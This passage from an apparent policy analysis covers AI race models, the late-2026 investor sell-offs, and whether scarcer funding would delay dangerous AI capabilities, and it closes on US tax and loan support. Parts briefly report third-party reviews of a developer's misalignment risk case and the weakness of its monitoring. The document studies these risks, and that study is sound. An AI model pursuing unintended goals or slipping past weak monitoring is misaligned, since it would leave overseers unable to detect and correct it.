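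The risk also depends on the prize for winning, which in the main scenario makes up half of the total value that the labs compete for or already hold. If the prize made up three-quarters, the labs would devote 95% of their compute to research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 81%. A large government contract reserved for the winner could have this effect. A rescue available to every lab would raise what the losers keep. If it tripled that amount, the prize would shrink to a quarter of the total, research to 8% of compute, and the probability of catastrophe to 49%. Gan does not discuss rescues, but the arithmetic implies that expecting one could make a race less intense even while it encourages each developer to spend more. But if the rescue also kept a third lab in a race that would otherwise have had two, the additional rival would raise the risk.

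State money for safety might lose part of its effect if labs respond by doing more research. When Gan raises the safety share of every lab's compute from 5% to 25%, the labs increase research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54%.

Cheap state loans could make it easier for rival AI firms to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, where a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. The less the firms discount future profits, the easier it is for them to hold back together. Cheap loans might help because they make distant profits worth more to the firms today. Private investors who want quick returns would make restraint harder.

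Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities. This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which knowledge of capabilities adds to the danger, but their firms can watch each other and respond over time, whereas Armstrong's teams choose once. According to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, revealing capabilities has two opposing effects because states may discover either a wide gap or a close race. A government could increase disclosure by attaching reporting duties to its subsidies, or reduce it by making the work secret.

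The size of the gap also matters when the rivals are countries. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between racing and pausing, and the better choice depends on the gap in their capabilities and the probability of a catastrophe. Under some conditions both would rather pause, but each needs to trust the other to do the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that a pause is harder to sustain between countries of similar capability, so catch-up subsidies might make a later agreement less stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the United States and China as identical players in a race, so it cannot represent a subsidy that helps only one of them.

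### What the models assume

Race models assume that safety slows developers down, so they are not evidence that it does. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, subtract safety from each team's score. If customers pay more for safer AI models, as in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, careful work can pay for itself. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may release AI too early in order to be first, or hold back too long to learn from their rivals' experience.

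The numbers are also illustrative. Gan took the 75% probability of catastrophe from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would devote half their compute to research. If the starting probability were 25%, the common rule would lower it by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

Evidence about how people behave in such races is rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development over safe development more often. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. This gives some support to catch-up subsidies, since a developer that is close behind may feel less need to gamble. A trailing developer's gamble can cause a disaster in reality, although it does no harm in the 2013 model with known capabilities, where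 the trailing team never wins.

Most of these models also leave out investors. In Gan's model, labs' compute doubles every six months whatever they do, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, development costs firms nothing. The models therefore offer some evidence of how developers would behave with the money, but not of whether private investors would have refused to provide it.

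## What happened to AI spending when investors pulled back

Models of AI races assume that funding is available. That assumption came into question in November 2026, when investors sold AI stocks heavily twice within three weeks. If market discipline works as a brake, spending on AI should have slowed afterward. By early December, lenders and shareholders had put financial pressure on the smaller companies that borrow to build data centers. The largest companies had not visibly cut their plans, and Anthropic had just held the biggest initial public offering (first sale of shares on a stock exchange) in history.

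### Two sell-offs

The first sell-off followed the US midterm elections of November 3, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* that voters also backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to curb data center construction. Stocks rose the day after the election, but on November 5 the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since President Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. The Associated Press described growing worries that the Democrats' victories would lead to moratoriums on data centers (*A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, KIRO 7, 2026).

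Suppliers to the AI boom lost far more than their biggest customers did, according to closing figures in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Company | Role in the AI boom | Fall in share price, November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Micro Devices | Designs AI chips | 17.3% |
| CoreWeave | Rents out computing power | 9.8% |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | 9.3% |
| GE Vernova | Makes power equipment | 7.5% |
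| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet | Build and use data centers | 2–4% each |

The hyperscalers have other large businesses, which explains part of the difference. But the pattern also fits investors fearing that companies would build less, because a hyperscaler that builds less keeps its cash while chipmakers lose sales.

Investors sold their shares on November 5 because they expected voters and politicians to slow construction, so the sell-off is a poor example of market discipline. In the safety-brake argument, construction slows because investors stop funding it.

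The second sell-off had more causes. In the week to November 20, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10%, its steepest weekly fall since 2020. As Croucher noted, the US government was paying nearly 5% on ten-year bonds, and the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid a personal scandal, and the company's shares fell 23% that week even though it had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. The technology analyst Dan Ives also cited the election and the backlash against data centers, calling the combination a "perfect storm". When Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, its shares soared and US stock futures rebounded.

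Interest rates had risen for reasons that had little to do with AI. According to the ECB, higher energy prices had pushed up inflation, and the major central banks had tightened monetary policy in response. Of the causes analysts named, only doubts about the return on AI spending were about the AI business itself.

Anthropic faced such doubts on its second day as a public company. Its shares were down more than 6.5% before trading opened on November 20, according to Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026). The company had committed to spending $900.9 billion, about half of it within five years. That half comes to roughly $90 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter rate. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote that the company would need much faster growth to justify its valuation. Still,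 investors had bought a record amount of its shares despite these commitments, during the worst week for technology stocks in six years. They had become more nervous about frontier AI but were still willing to fund it.

### Where money became scarce

The pressure was greatest on *neoclouds*, smaller companies that borrow to buy AI chips and then rent out the computing power. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that the spread on five-year credit default swaps for CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, reached a record on November 5. A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. The spread is that fee as a percentage of the insured debt, so it rises when investors think default is more likely. At a spread of 6%, for example, insuring $10 million of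 debt costs $600,000 a year. If lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, that spread implies a chance of default of roughly 10% a year.

Neoclouds were in trouble before the election. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) reported in October, citing the *Financial Times*, that some of CoreWeave's bonds were trading at distressed prices. SB Energy, part of Japan's SoftBank group, and Firmus Grid, an Australian company backed by Nvidia, had postponed or shelved their initial public offerings. Some industry executives expected the number of neoclouds to fall from several hundred to between seven and ten.

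In early December, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts cut their forecast of spending by neoclouds and data center developers between 2027 and 2030. *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reported a cut of about 40%, to $754.8 billion, and attributed it to more expensive capital, difficulty getting permits and construction delays. Prior's *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%* (2026) linked the cut to a widening "capital divide" in AI.

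A 40% reduction to that figure removes about $500 billion, or $126 billion a year. Five technology giants planned to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The forecast annual loss is about 15% of that amount, and the five companies may offset some of it by building capacity they would otherwise have rented.

Even then, CoreWeave could still find investors. On the day its shares fell on the new forecast, it announced that the trading firm Jane Street would invest another $3 billion, on top of $1 billion in April. Selling new shares is an expensive way to raise money when the stock price has halved, but it adds no debt that the company could default on.

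Suppliers and customers applied some discipline too. Nvidia said it would be "disciplined and selective" about financing its customers. Bloomberg News reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of projects by the neoclouds Nebius, IREN and Nscale. As early as June, the data center builder Crusoe had paused a project in Wyoming after failing to win customers, including Google (Collins, 2026, *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*). Crusoe didn't have to forecast the long-run profits of AI to make that decision, because a building without tenants loses money immediately.

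The hyperscalers' finances had also weakened. The ECB found in November that free cash flow had turned negative in 2026 for most of the US hyperscalers. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a London research firm's September projection that capital expenditure would consume nearly all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow that year. Lichtenberg reported the ECB's observation that the extra interest on hyperscalers' bonds had risen relative to other corporate debt. Market discipline ordinarily works this way, but it only makes borrowing more expensive, and these companies could still afford to pay.

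### What builders and buyers did

Construction had run into trouble months before investors sold. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel or delay projects worth $130 billion, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, estimated that $64 billion of planned investment stopped in the third quarter. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) put the year's cancellations amid local opposition at $260 billion or more by early November. Some of these figures mix delays with cancellations, so they cannot be added. Developers dropped most of these projects before the first sell-off, so the fall in share prices cannot have caused those decisions.

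The *Financial Times* count that 정 summarized, which covers at least 47 large projects that developers had delayed or withdrawn or that officials had refused, also lists shortages of power and money as causes. It includes no judgment about whether AI will be profitable. OpenAI's Stargate program, a set of huge data centers it is building with Oracle and SoftBank, fell behind at some sites because of power and permits. A $45 billion deal between Anthropic and Nscale was in doubt because Anthropic might be able to cancel if Nscale could not finance a data center in West Virginia or deliver it on time. If lenders refused to fund Nscale and the deal ended, Anthropic would lose a supplier of compute. This is the clearest way that scarce credit could slow a frontier developer that has no trouble raising money itself.

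Forecasts for later years depend mostly on politics. Analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US data center capacity expected to open in 2028. Ives expected at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centers never to be built and up to 20% to face much longer regulatory delays. He now expected spending growth to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He did not expect spending itself to fall, and wrote that the large technology companies would still easily spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. If he was counting the same five companies, that would be at least a fifth more than the top of their planned range for 2026.

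Most projects due to open in 2027 are already under way, according to EconoTimes, and the risk falls on those planned for 2028 and beyond. Models trained in 2027 will therefore run largely in buildings that were under construction before the election. Some of the lost capacity may also move abroad. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the day after the vote that every hyperscaler was considering building outside the United States.

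A fall in share prices takes no cash out of these projects, but it hurts a company that needs to issue new shares, whose lenders treat the fall as a warning, or whose shareholders can replace the management. Hyperscalers normally revise their spending plans when they report quarterly results, and the next reports were not due until early 2027. On November 20 Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, wrote that investors feared a peak in spending without "any compelling evidence as yet". By early December the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo thought that growth in the hyperscalers' AI spending might have peaked. A month is too short to tell who was right.

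### The trend in chips

Chip sales are a better measure of compute than spending plans, because an announced data center adds no computing power until it has chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia's figures in this estimate end in July 2026, so the trend cannot yet show any effect of the November sell-offs, but it gives a baseline for judging one.

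Sales were still strong in the following months. Broadcom, which helps make Google's own AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Even if sales of computing power stopped growing, developers would still end up with much more compute. If sales grow steadily at 2.5 times a year, all the computing power sold to date equals 1/ln 2.5, or about 1.1, years of sales at the current rate. If sales then stayed flat for a year, the total would rise by about 90%, compared with 150% if the growth had continued. This ignores old chips that wear out, but it shows why a peak in spending would be a weak brake. To hold the world's compute at its present level, buyers would have to buy almost nothing except replacements.

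Frontier developers' own spending had been rising even faster. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year.

### Earlier scares

Earlier investor scares did little to slow AI spending. In January 2025 AI stocks fell sharply after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a capable model that had apparently cost little to train, raising fears that developers would need fewer chips. According to Chicago Booth, the big hyperscalers still spent about $380 billion on capital projects that year and were expected to spend roughly double that in 2026.

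A second scare came in July 2026. Subhani (2026) reported in *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* that large institutional investors had sold technology stocks at an unprecedented pace in the last week of the month, worried that earnings were not keeping up with capital spending. The Nasdaq had its worst July in 20 years, though it fell only 3.2%. Prices recovered by mid-August, and the index reached a record on October 6. The hyperscalers spent far more in the third quarter than a year earlier.

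These episodes are a weaker guide to November than they appear. The hyperscalers entered 2025 after years of funding most of their investment from profits, so they could ignore a bad week on the stock market. In late 2026 they needed to borrow, and interest rates were rising. The July 2026 scare is a closer match because Amazon's free cash flow had already turned negative in the March quarter, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI debt just hit $350bn*. But the scare came before US interest rates rose late in the summer.

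AI spending held up in 2026. This does not show how private investors would have behaved alone, because the US government was already supporting the industry with loans, tax relief and help with permits.

### Why the private check is incomplete

Private investors cannot easily discipline a laboratory whose parent company is very rich. Google had a cash flow of roughly $64 billion in a single quarter, according to The Next Web. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together paid about $10 billion in interest in the whole previous year, even though their debt had doubled in five years. Doubling the interest rate on that debt would cost the five companies about another $10 billion a year, less than a sixth of Google's cash flow in that one quarter. Oracle is the weakest of the five, and its debt has reached about 2.5 times its annual sales. Lenders therefore have a lot of influence over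 Oracle, some over Amazon, and little over Google.

Shareholders face a different obstacle at founder-controlled companies. Shares with extra votes let Mark Zuckerberg outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a similar position at Alphabet. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling owner. Founders with this control can still respond to investors. In 2022, Meta lost almost two-thirds of its market value while spending heavily on virtual reality, and Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people and reduced planned capital expenditure. But this was his choice, and a founder who believes that the first company to build very powerful AI will win everything may choose differently.

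Supplier finance also makes the results that investors rely on look better. The ECB warned that when a chipmaker pays for part of its customer's purchases, the deal inflates the expected revenue of both companies. In 2026, for example, Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave, which buys its chips. Alphabet and Amazon also record gains in the value of their stakes in Anthropic as "other income", so a rise in Anthropic's valuation makes them look more profitable and may reassure their own shareholders about AI. But if Anthropic's shares fall, its backers report lower profits, and a chipmaker that loses confidence withdraws its support just when customers find it hardest to borrow elsewhere. Supplier finance therefore probably delays the market's brake on AI spending and then makes it more abrupt.

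The investors who ultimately supply the money may be slow to withdraw it. In a paper for the ECB's 2026 forum on central banking, Slok (2026) notes that pension funds, insurance companies and sovereign wealth funds supply much more of the money in this boom than in earlier ones. Their obligations run for decades, so they can hold a data center for 20 years, whereas a bank may lose its deposits overnight. Slok considers this a more stable way to pay for long-lived assets. That stability makes the funding a slower brake on AI spending, although these investors can still refuse the next project. Sovereign wealth funds are also state investors, so some of the "private" money comes from governments.

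Stress could also spread through faster channels. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes the hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet commitments as "shadow borrowing". Banks provide credit lines to the companies that own the data centers, and those companies might have to refinance their loans at a bad moment. Chicago Booth's stress test of this system estimated losses of up to $140 billion, mostly outside the regulated banks. Losses on that scale would hurt the lenders but would not force a rescue like the one after the 2008 banking crisis.

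When investors pull back, they may hurt neoclouds more than the frontier developers that a safety brake is meant to slow. Wood thought that if Nvidia stopped backing neoclouds, the most speculative part of the demand for compute could vanish, which "should lower compute prices for others". Those others include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Similarly, when the telecom boom of the late 1990s ended, many of the companies that had built the networks went bankrupt, but the networks survived and demand eventually caught up with them. AI chips lose their value much faster than cables do, but they have no shortage of users now. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for the text and code that AI models produce appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A wave of neocloud bankruptcies could therefore leave frontier developers with cheaper compute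 and fewer competitors for it.

OpenAI has the least protection because it has no profitable parent company and relies on outsiders to fund its losses. Those outsiders were under pressure in November. Shares in SoftBank, one of its main backers, fell 14.5% on November 20 alone. If private investors ever force a frontier developer to cut back, OpenAI will probably be the first.

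## Whether less money would make AI safer

If investors force OpenAI to cut back, any gain in safety will depend on how much later dangerous capabilities arrive and on what OpenAI and its rivals do in the meantime. Forecasters have estimated the delay, but only under strong assumptions. There is less evidence on how developers behave, and most of it comes from companies that had plenty of money and feared their competitors.

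### How far a compute slowdown delays capabilities

The forecasts measure capability by *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

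Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. In their model, a longer time horizon requires more effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need compute. Money therefore counts twice, and the model reduces to

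growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so c, the ratio of the time horizon's growth rate to compute's, is constant. It is about 0.9 by the paper's estimates. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months. If compute only doubles each year, its logarithmic growth rate is halved, and the time horizon doubles about every 14 months.

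To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms, so differences between them come mainly from compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with a similar slope in both families. The line flattened slightly at the top, which hints at diminishing returns. Two families are a small sample, and the researchers do not treat the result as decisive.

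For future spending, the forecast uses OpenAI's projections up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*. On that path, compute grows at roughly its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. Models would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the old trend implies. They would complete one-week tasks two years later than the trend implies, or seven years later if returns diminish as the Llama and Qwen data suggest.

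The delays are longest for the hardest tasks, because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow years. This supports the case for a brake, since the most dangerous capabilities are probably among the last to arrive. The assumed path was also a company's plan for growth, so investors who refused to fund it would cause a longer delay.

### Compute, ideas and AI researchers

Progress has since been faster than the old trend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 20, 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that pace, models would reach one-month tasks, or about 167 working hours, in the second half of 2027. In the 2025 model, such growth would require compute to grow about fourteenfold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's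 computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. METR's newer tasks are harder, so the two trends are not exactly comparable, but something besides compute has probably sped up progress.

AI-assisted research is the most likely candidate. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that chips, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress, which rules out AI continually improving its own software without more chips. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and public models have now reached that level.

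Most of the METR staff involved in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about double speed, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). One indicator in Anthropic's private risk report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the judgment.

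AI systems that do research need chips, so a shortage of money would slow them too. Estimates of past progress give compute the largest role. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development? (2026)* attributes frontier advances mainly to nearly 5,000-fold growth in training compute, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from algorithms that developers share. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about four-fifths of their combined gain.

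Some of the algorithmic gain may have come from spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI (2025)* traces 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, both of which help more at larger scale. Epoch AI warns that some estimates of software progress could change by almost a factor of ten under different assumptions. None of these figures covers the AI-assisted research of late 2026. A funding squeeze in 2027 would probably still slow progress, but by less than the proportional rule of 2025 implies.

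### What the extra time could buy

More time matters because the case that today's models are safe still rests largely on what they cannot do. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training.

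The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

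A safety argument that depends on a model's lack of ability stops working as models improve. In May, METR (2026) accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because evidence beyond Anthropic's showed that the model could not do the research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

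At the current pace, AI time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) grow about tenfold in a year. If they took twice as long to double, they would grow about threefold. Evaluators would then have more time to replace arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous with arguments based on tested safeguards. Lawmakers would also have more time. California's governor vetoed one frontier AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later, and legislatures seldom move much faster than that.

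Alignment research is less certain to benefit from a funding cut, because it also costs money. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on capabilities and $0.5 billion on safety research, and needs to spend another $30 billion on capabilities to reach a dangerous level. Investors then halve its budget.

| How the developer responds | Years until the dangerous level | Safety spending by then |
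|---|---|---|
| No cut | 3.0 | $1.5 billion |
| Halves both | 6.0 | $1.5 billion |
| Stops safety research and spends everything on capabilities | 5.7 | $0 |
| Keeps safety research whole | 6.3 | $3.2 billion |

If the developer halves its budgets for both capabilities and safety, the world gets three more years but no additional safety research. The extra time helps only with work that needs time more than money, such as careful thought, legislation and experience with weaker models. If the developer protects its safety budget, it does twice as much safety research before the danger arrives, but if it sacrifices that research, the extra years may be worth very little.

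*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) reaches a compatible result with a fuller model, in which a regulator moves compute into safety research but limits both the delay and the loss to customers. In this model, moving compute from customers to safety early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. None of the tested rules that also slowed capability research did more than one percentage point better. In Gan's earlier race model, a common limit on research made the transition several times longer and cut the risk far more. A short delay seems to add little to a real increase in safety work, but a long one can reduce risk a great deal. Withdrawing investment guarantees neither a long delay nor more safety work.

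### What developers do when money is short

A company that has to save money quickly tends to cut work that won't bring in revenue soon. In early 2023, while it was putting billions into OpenAI, Microsoft laid off the ethics and society team in its AI division as part of 10,000 job cuts, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Microsoft was very profitable at the time, so a developer that could not pay its bills might cut deeper. Developers rarely publish the size of their safety teams, so how they release models and change their own rules is better evidence.

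The evidence points more to competition than to a shortage of money as the reason AI companies cut back on safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round, the largest any private technology company had raised. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more capable models. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, blames competitive pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the criticism that the new version dropped the company's commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not give assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary flexibility.

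Money can also make it easier for developers to show restraint. Amodei answered his critics with a list of safety measures that had cost Anthropic business, including strict biological filters and the delayed release of a model called Mythos. Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted the company, and a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August 2026, as Voss recounts. Anthropic was close to breaking even by the third quarter. A developer that needed a military contract to pay for its data centers would find it much harder to refuse, and a cut in funding would leave more developers in that position.

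OpenAI is a partial counterexample. According to Voss, it paused its largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) in August 2026, after cybersecurity researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the company's own risk rules. The pause cut off some business customers mid-task. OpenAI was losing a lot of money at the time, so losses do not always prevent a costly precaution. But investors were still covering those losses, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the investors had stopped.

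The industry's most prominent call for restraint also came when money was plentiful. In September 2026, the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew wide attention to safety (Perrigo, *The AI Tipping Point*, 2026). Amodei then called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether this was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. If money were short, these motives would be even harder to tell apart, since a developer that could not afford its next training run might claim to be holding back out of caution.

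Investors also push developers to go faster. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, then preparing to go public, had to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. A nervous investor can therefore ask a developer to spend less or ship sooner, and the developer can often meet either demand by testing less. Less money for AI might also hurt independent evaluators, since Mills reports concerns that they share investors and funders with the industry.

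A developer that runs out of money may merge with a richer one. Having fewer rivals would make development safer in most models of AI races. But the most likely buyer is a hyperscaler, whose profits would shield the developer from pressure from outside investors. A severe funding squeeze on OpenAI could therefore leave it less exposed to the next one.

### When the money comes back

A pause in spending can end in a sudden jump in capability. Suppose a developer can't afford larger training runs for two years, while algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. When the money returns, each chip can do the work that about 12 did before. The developer then takes one large step instead of building a series of models that people could study one at a time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and behavior change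 suddenly with scale, and a large step would make such a change harder to notice in time.

Followers could catch up even faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. If a funding squeeze stopped the leaders from advancing for a year, a rival could match them with a sixteenth or less of the compute they had used. The leaders would then face more competitors when they resumed.

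Both effects are weaker if the funding squeeze also stops the experiments that lead to better algorithms. They also depend on whether other companies keep buying chips. If investors abandoned AI developers while other companies kept building data centers, developers could use those chips once funding returned. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is already outside the top laboratories. If construction stopped as well, fewer idle chips would be available.

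The deeper weakness of a market brake is that investors respond to returns, which may be highest when the danger is greatest. Customers will pay a lot for a model that can work unsupervised for a month, but the same ability would let a misaligned model do far more damage before anyone noticed. If a developer short of money produced such a model, investors would probably return quickly to fund its successor.

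Even investors who cared about the danger could not easily judge it, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR relied on. Investors respond to harm that costs the company money, and Mills reports that some people who expect a safe future for AI, including President Trump, point to the prospect of civil or criminal liability. Liability gives investors a reason to care about lawsuits and harmed customers, but much less reason to care about a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

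## United States: loans, tax relief, power and talk of public stakes

If investors did pull back, the US government could offset some of the lost funding with public money. Since mid-2025 it has helped the AI industry through the tax code, energy loans, a stake in a chipmaker, looser rules for bonds and a new permitting law. Most of this help makes chips, factories and electricity cheaper or quicker to get, which benefits frontier developers when they buy or rent them. Very little of it is money for the developers themselves.

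| Support | Date | Amount | Direct recipients | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate write-offs for equipment and research | July 2025 | No fixed limit | Profitable companies | Taxpayers, who wait longer for revenue |
| 35% credit for chip factories | July 2025 | No fixed limit | Chipmakers | Taxpayers |
| Shares in Intel | August 2025 | $8.9 billion | Intel | Taxpayers, alongside other shareholders |
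| Loans for reactor parts | June 2026 | Up to $17.5 billion | Utilities and energy companies | Taxpayers, once the owners' equity is gone |
| Loan for the Texas grid | July 2026 | Up to $3.26 billion | AEP Texas, a utility | Taxpayers, if the utility cannot repay |
| Relief from bond rules | August 2026 | No public money | Sellers of some data center bonds | Buyers of the bonds |
| Faster permits | December 2026 | Little public money | Builders of energy projects and other infrastructure | People whom a project harms, who have less time to sue |

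Frontier developers receive direct government money mainly through contracts. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's costs averaged about $227 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the full value of its contract would have covered less than a day.

### Tax relief

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including AI chips, in the year they start using it. The previous law was phasing out this option and would have ended it in 2027, after which companies would have had to spread the deductions over six tax years. The act also restored immediate deductions for research done in the United States.

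Suppose a hyperscaler buys $10 billion of chips. At the 21% corporate tax rate, deducting the cost saves it $2.1 billion in tax under either the ordinary depreciation schedule or the immediate write-off. The company gets $420 million of that in the first year under the ordinary schedule, and all of it under the immediate write-off. If it could earn 8% a year on the money, getting it early is worth about $260 million, or 2.6% of the price of the chips. A discount that small will rarely turn a bad investment into a good one.

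The effect on cash is much larger. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend at least $720 billion in 2026. If half of that went on equipment in the United States, and the companies had enough taxable profit to use the deductions, they would keep about $60 billion more in the first year than under the ordinary depreciation schedule. Three of the four had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The tax deferral is in effect an interest-free loan from the Treasury, at a time when bond investors are asking these companies for higher interest.

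A developer that loses money gains much less from these write-offs. An extra deduction saves OpenAI nothing until it has profits to tax. OpenAI may gain indirectly if the owner of a data center passes on some of its tax saving as lower rent, much as Chrysler turned its unused deductions into cash in 1981. The write-offs therefore give the most help to profitable companies, which market discipline constrains least.

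Congress also raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% of the investment if construction starts by the end of 2026. A $20 billion factory would receive a $7 billion credit, which the government pays in cash if the company owes too little tax to use it all. In late 2025 OpenAI proposed extending this credit to more of the AI supply chain. Leicht considers the proposal sound and thinks critics misrepresented it as a bid for a bailout.

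The credit would have been a far bigger subsidy than the write-offs. Investors in the earlier example refused a $10 billion training run because it would return only $7.5 billion on average. If the whole cost were servers that qualified for the credit, the run would cost investors $6.5 billion, and they would fund it. A company without profits could have collected the credit too.

### Intel and the power grid

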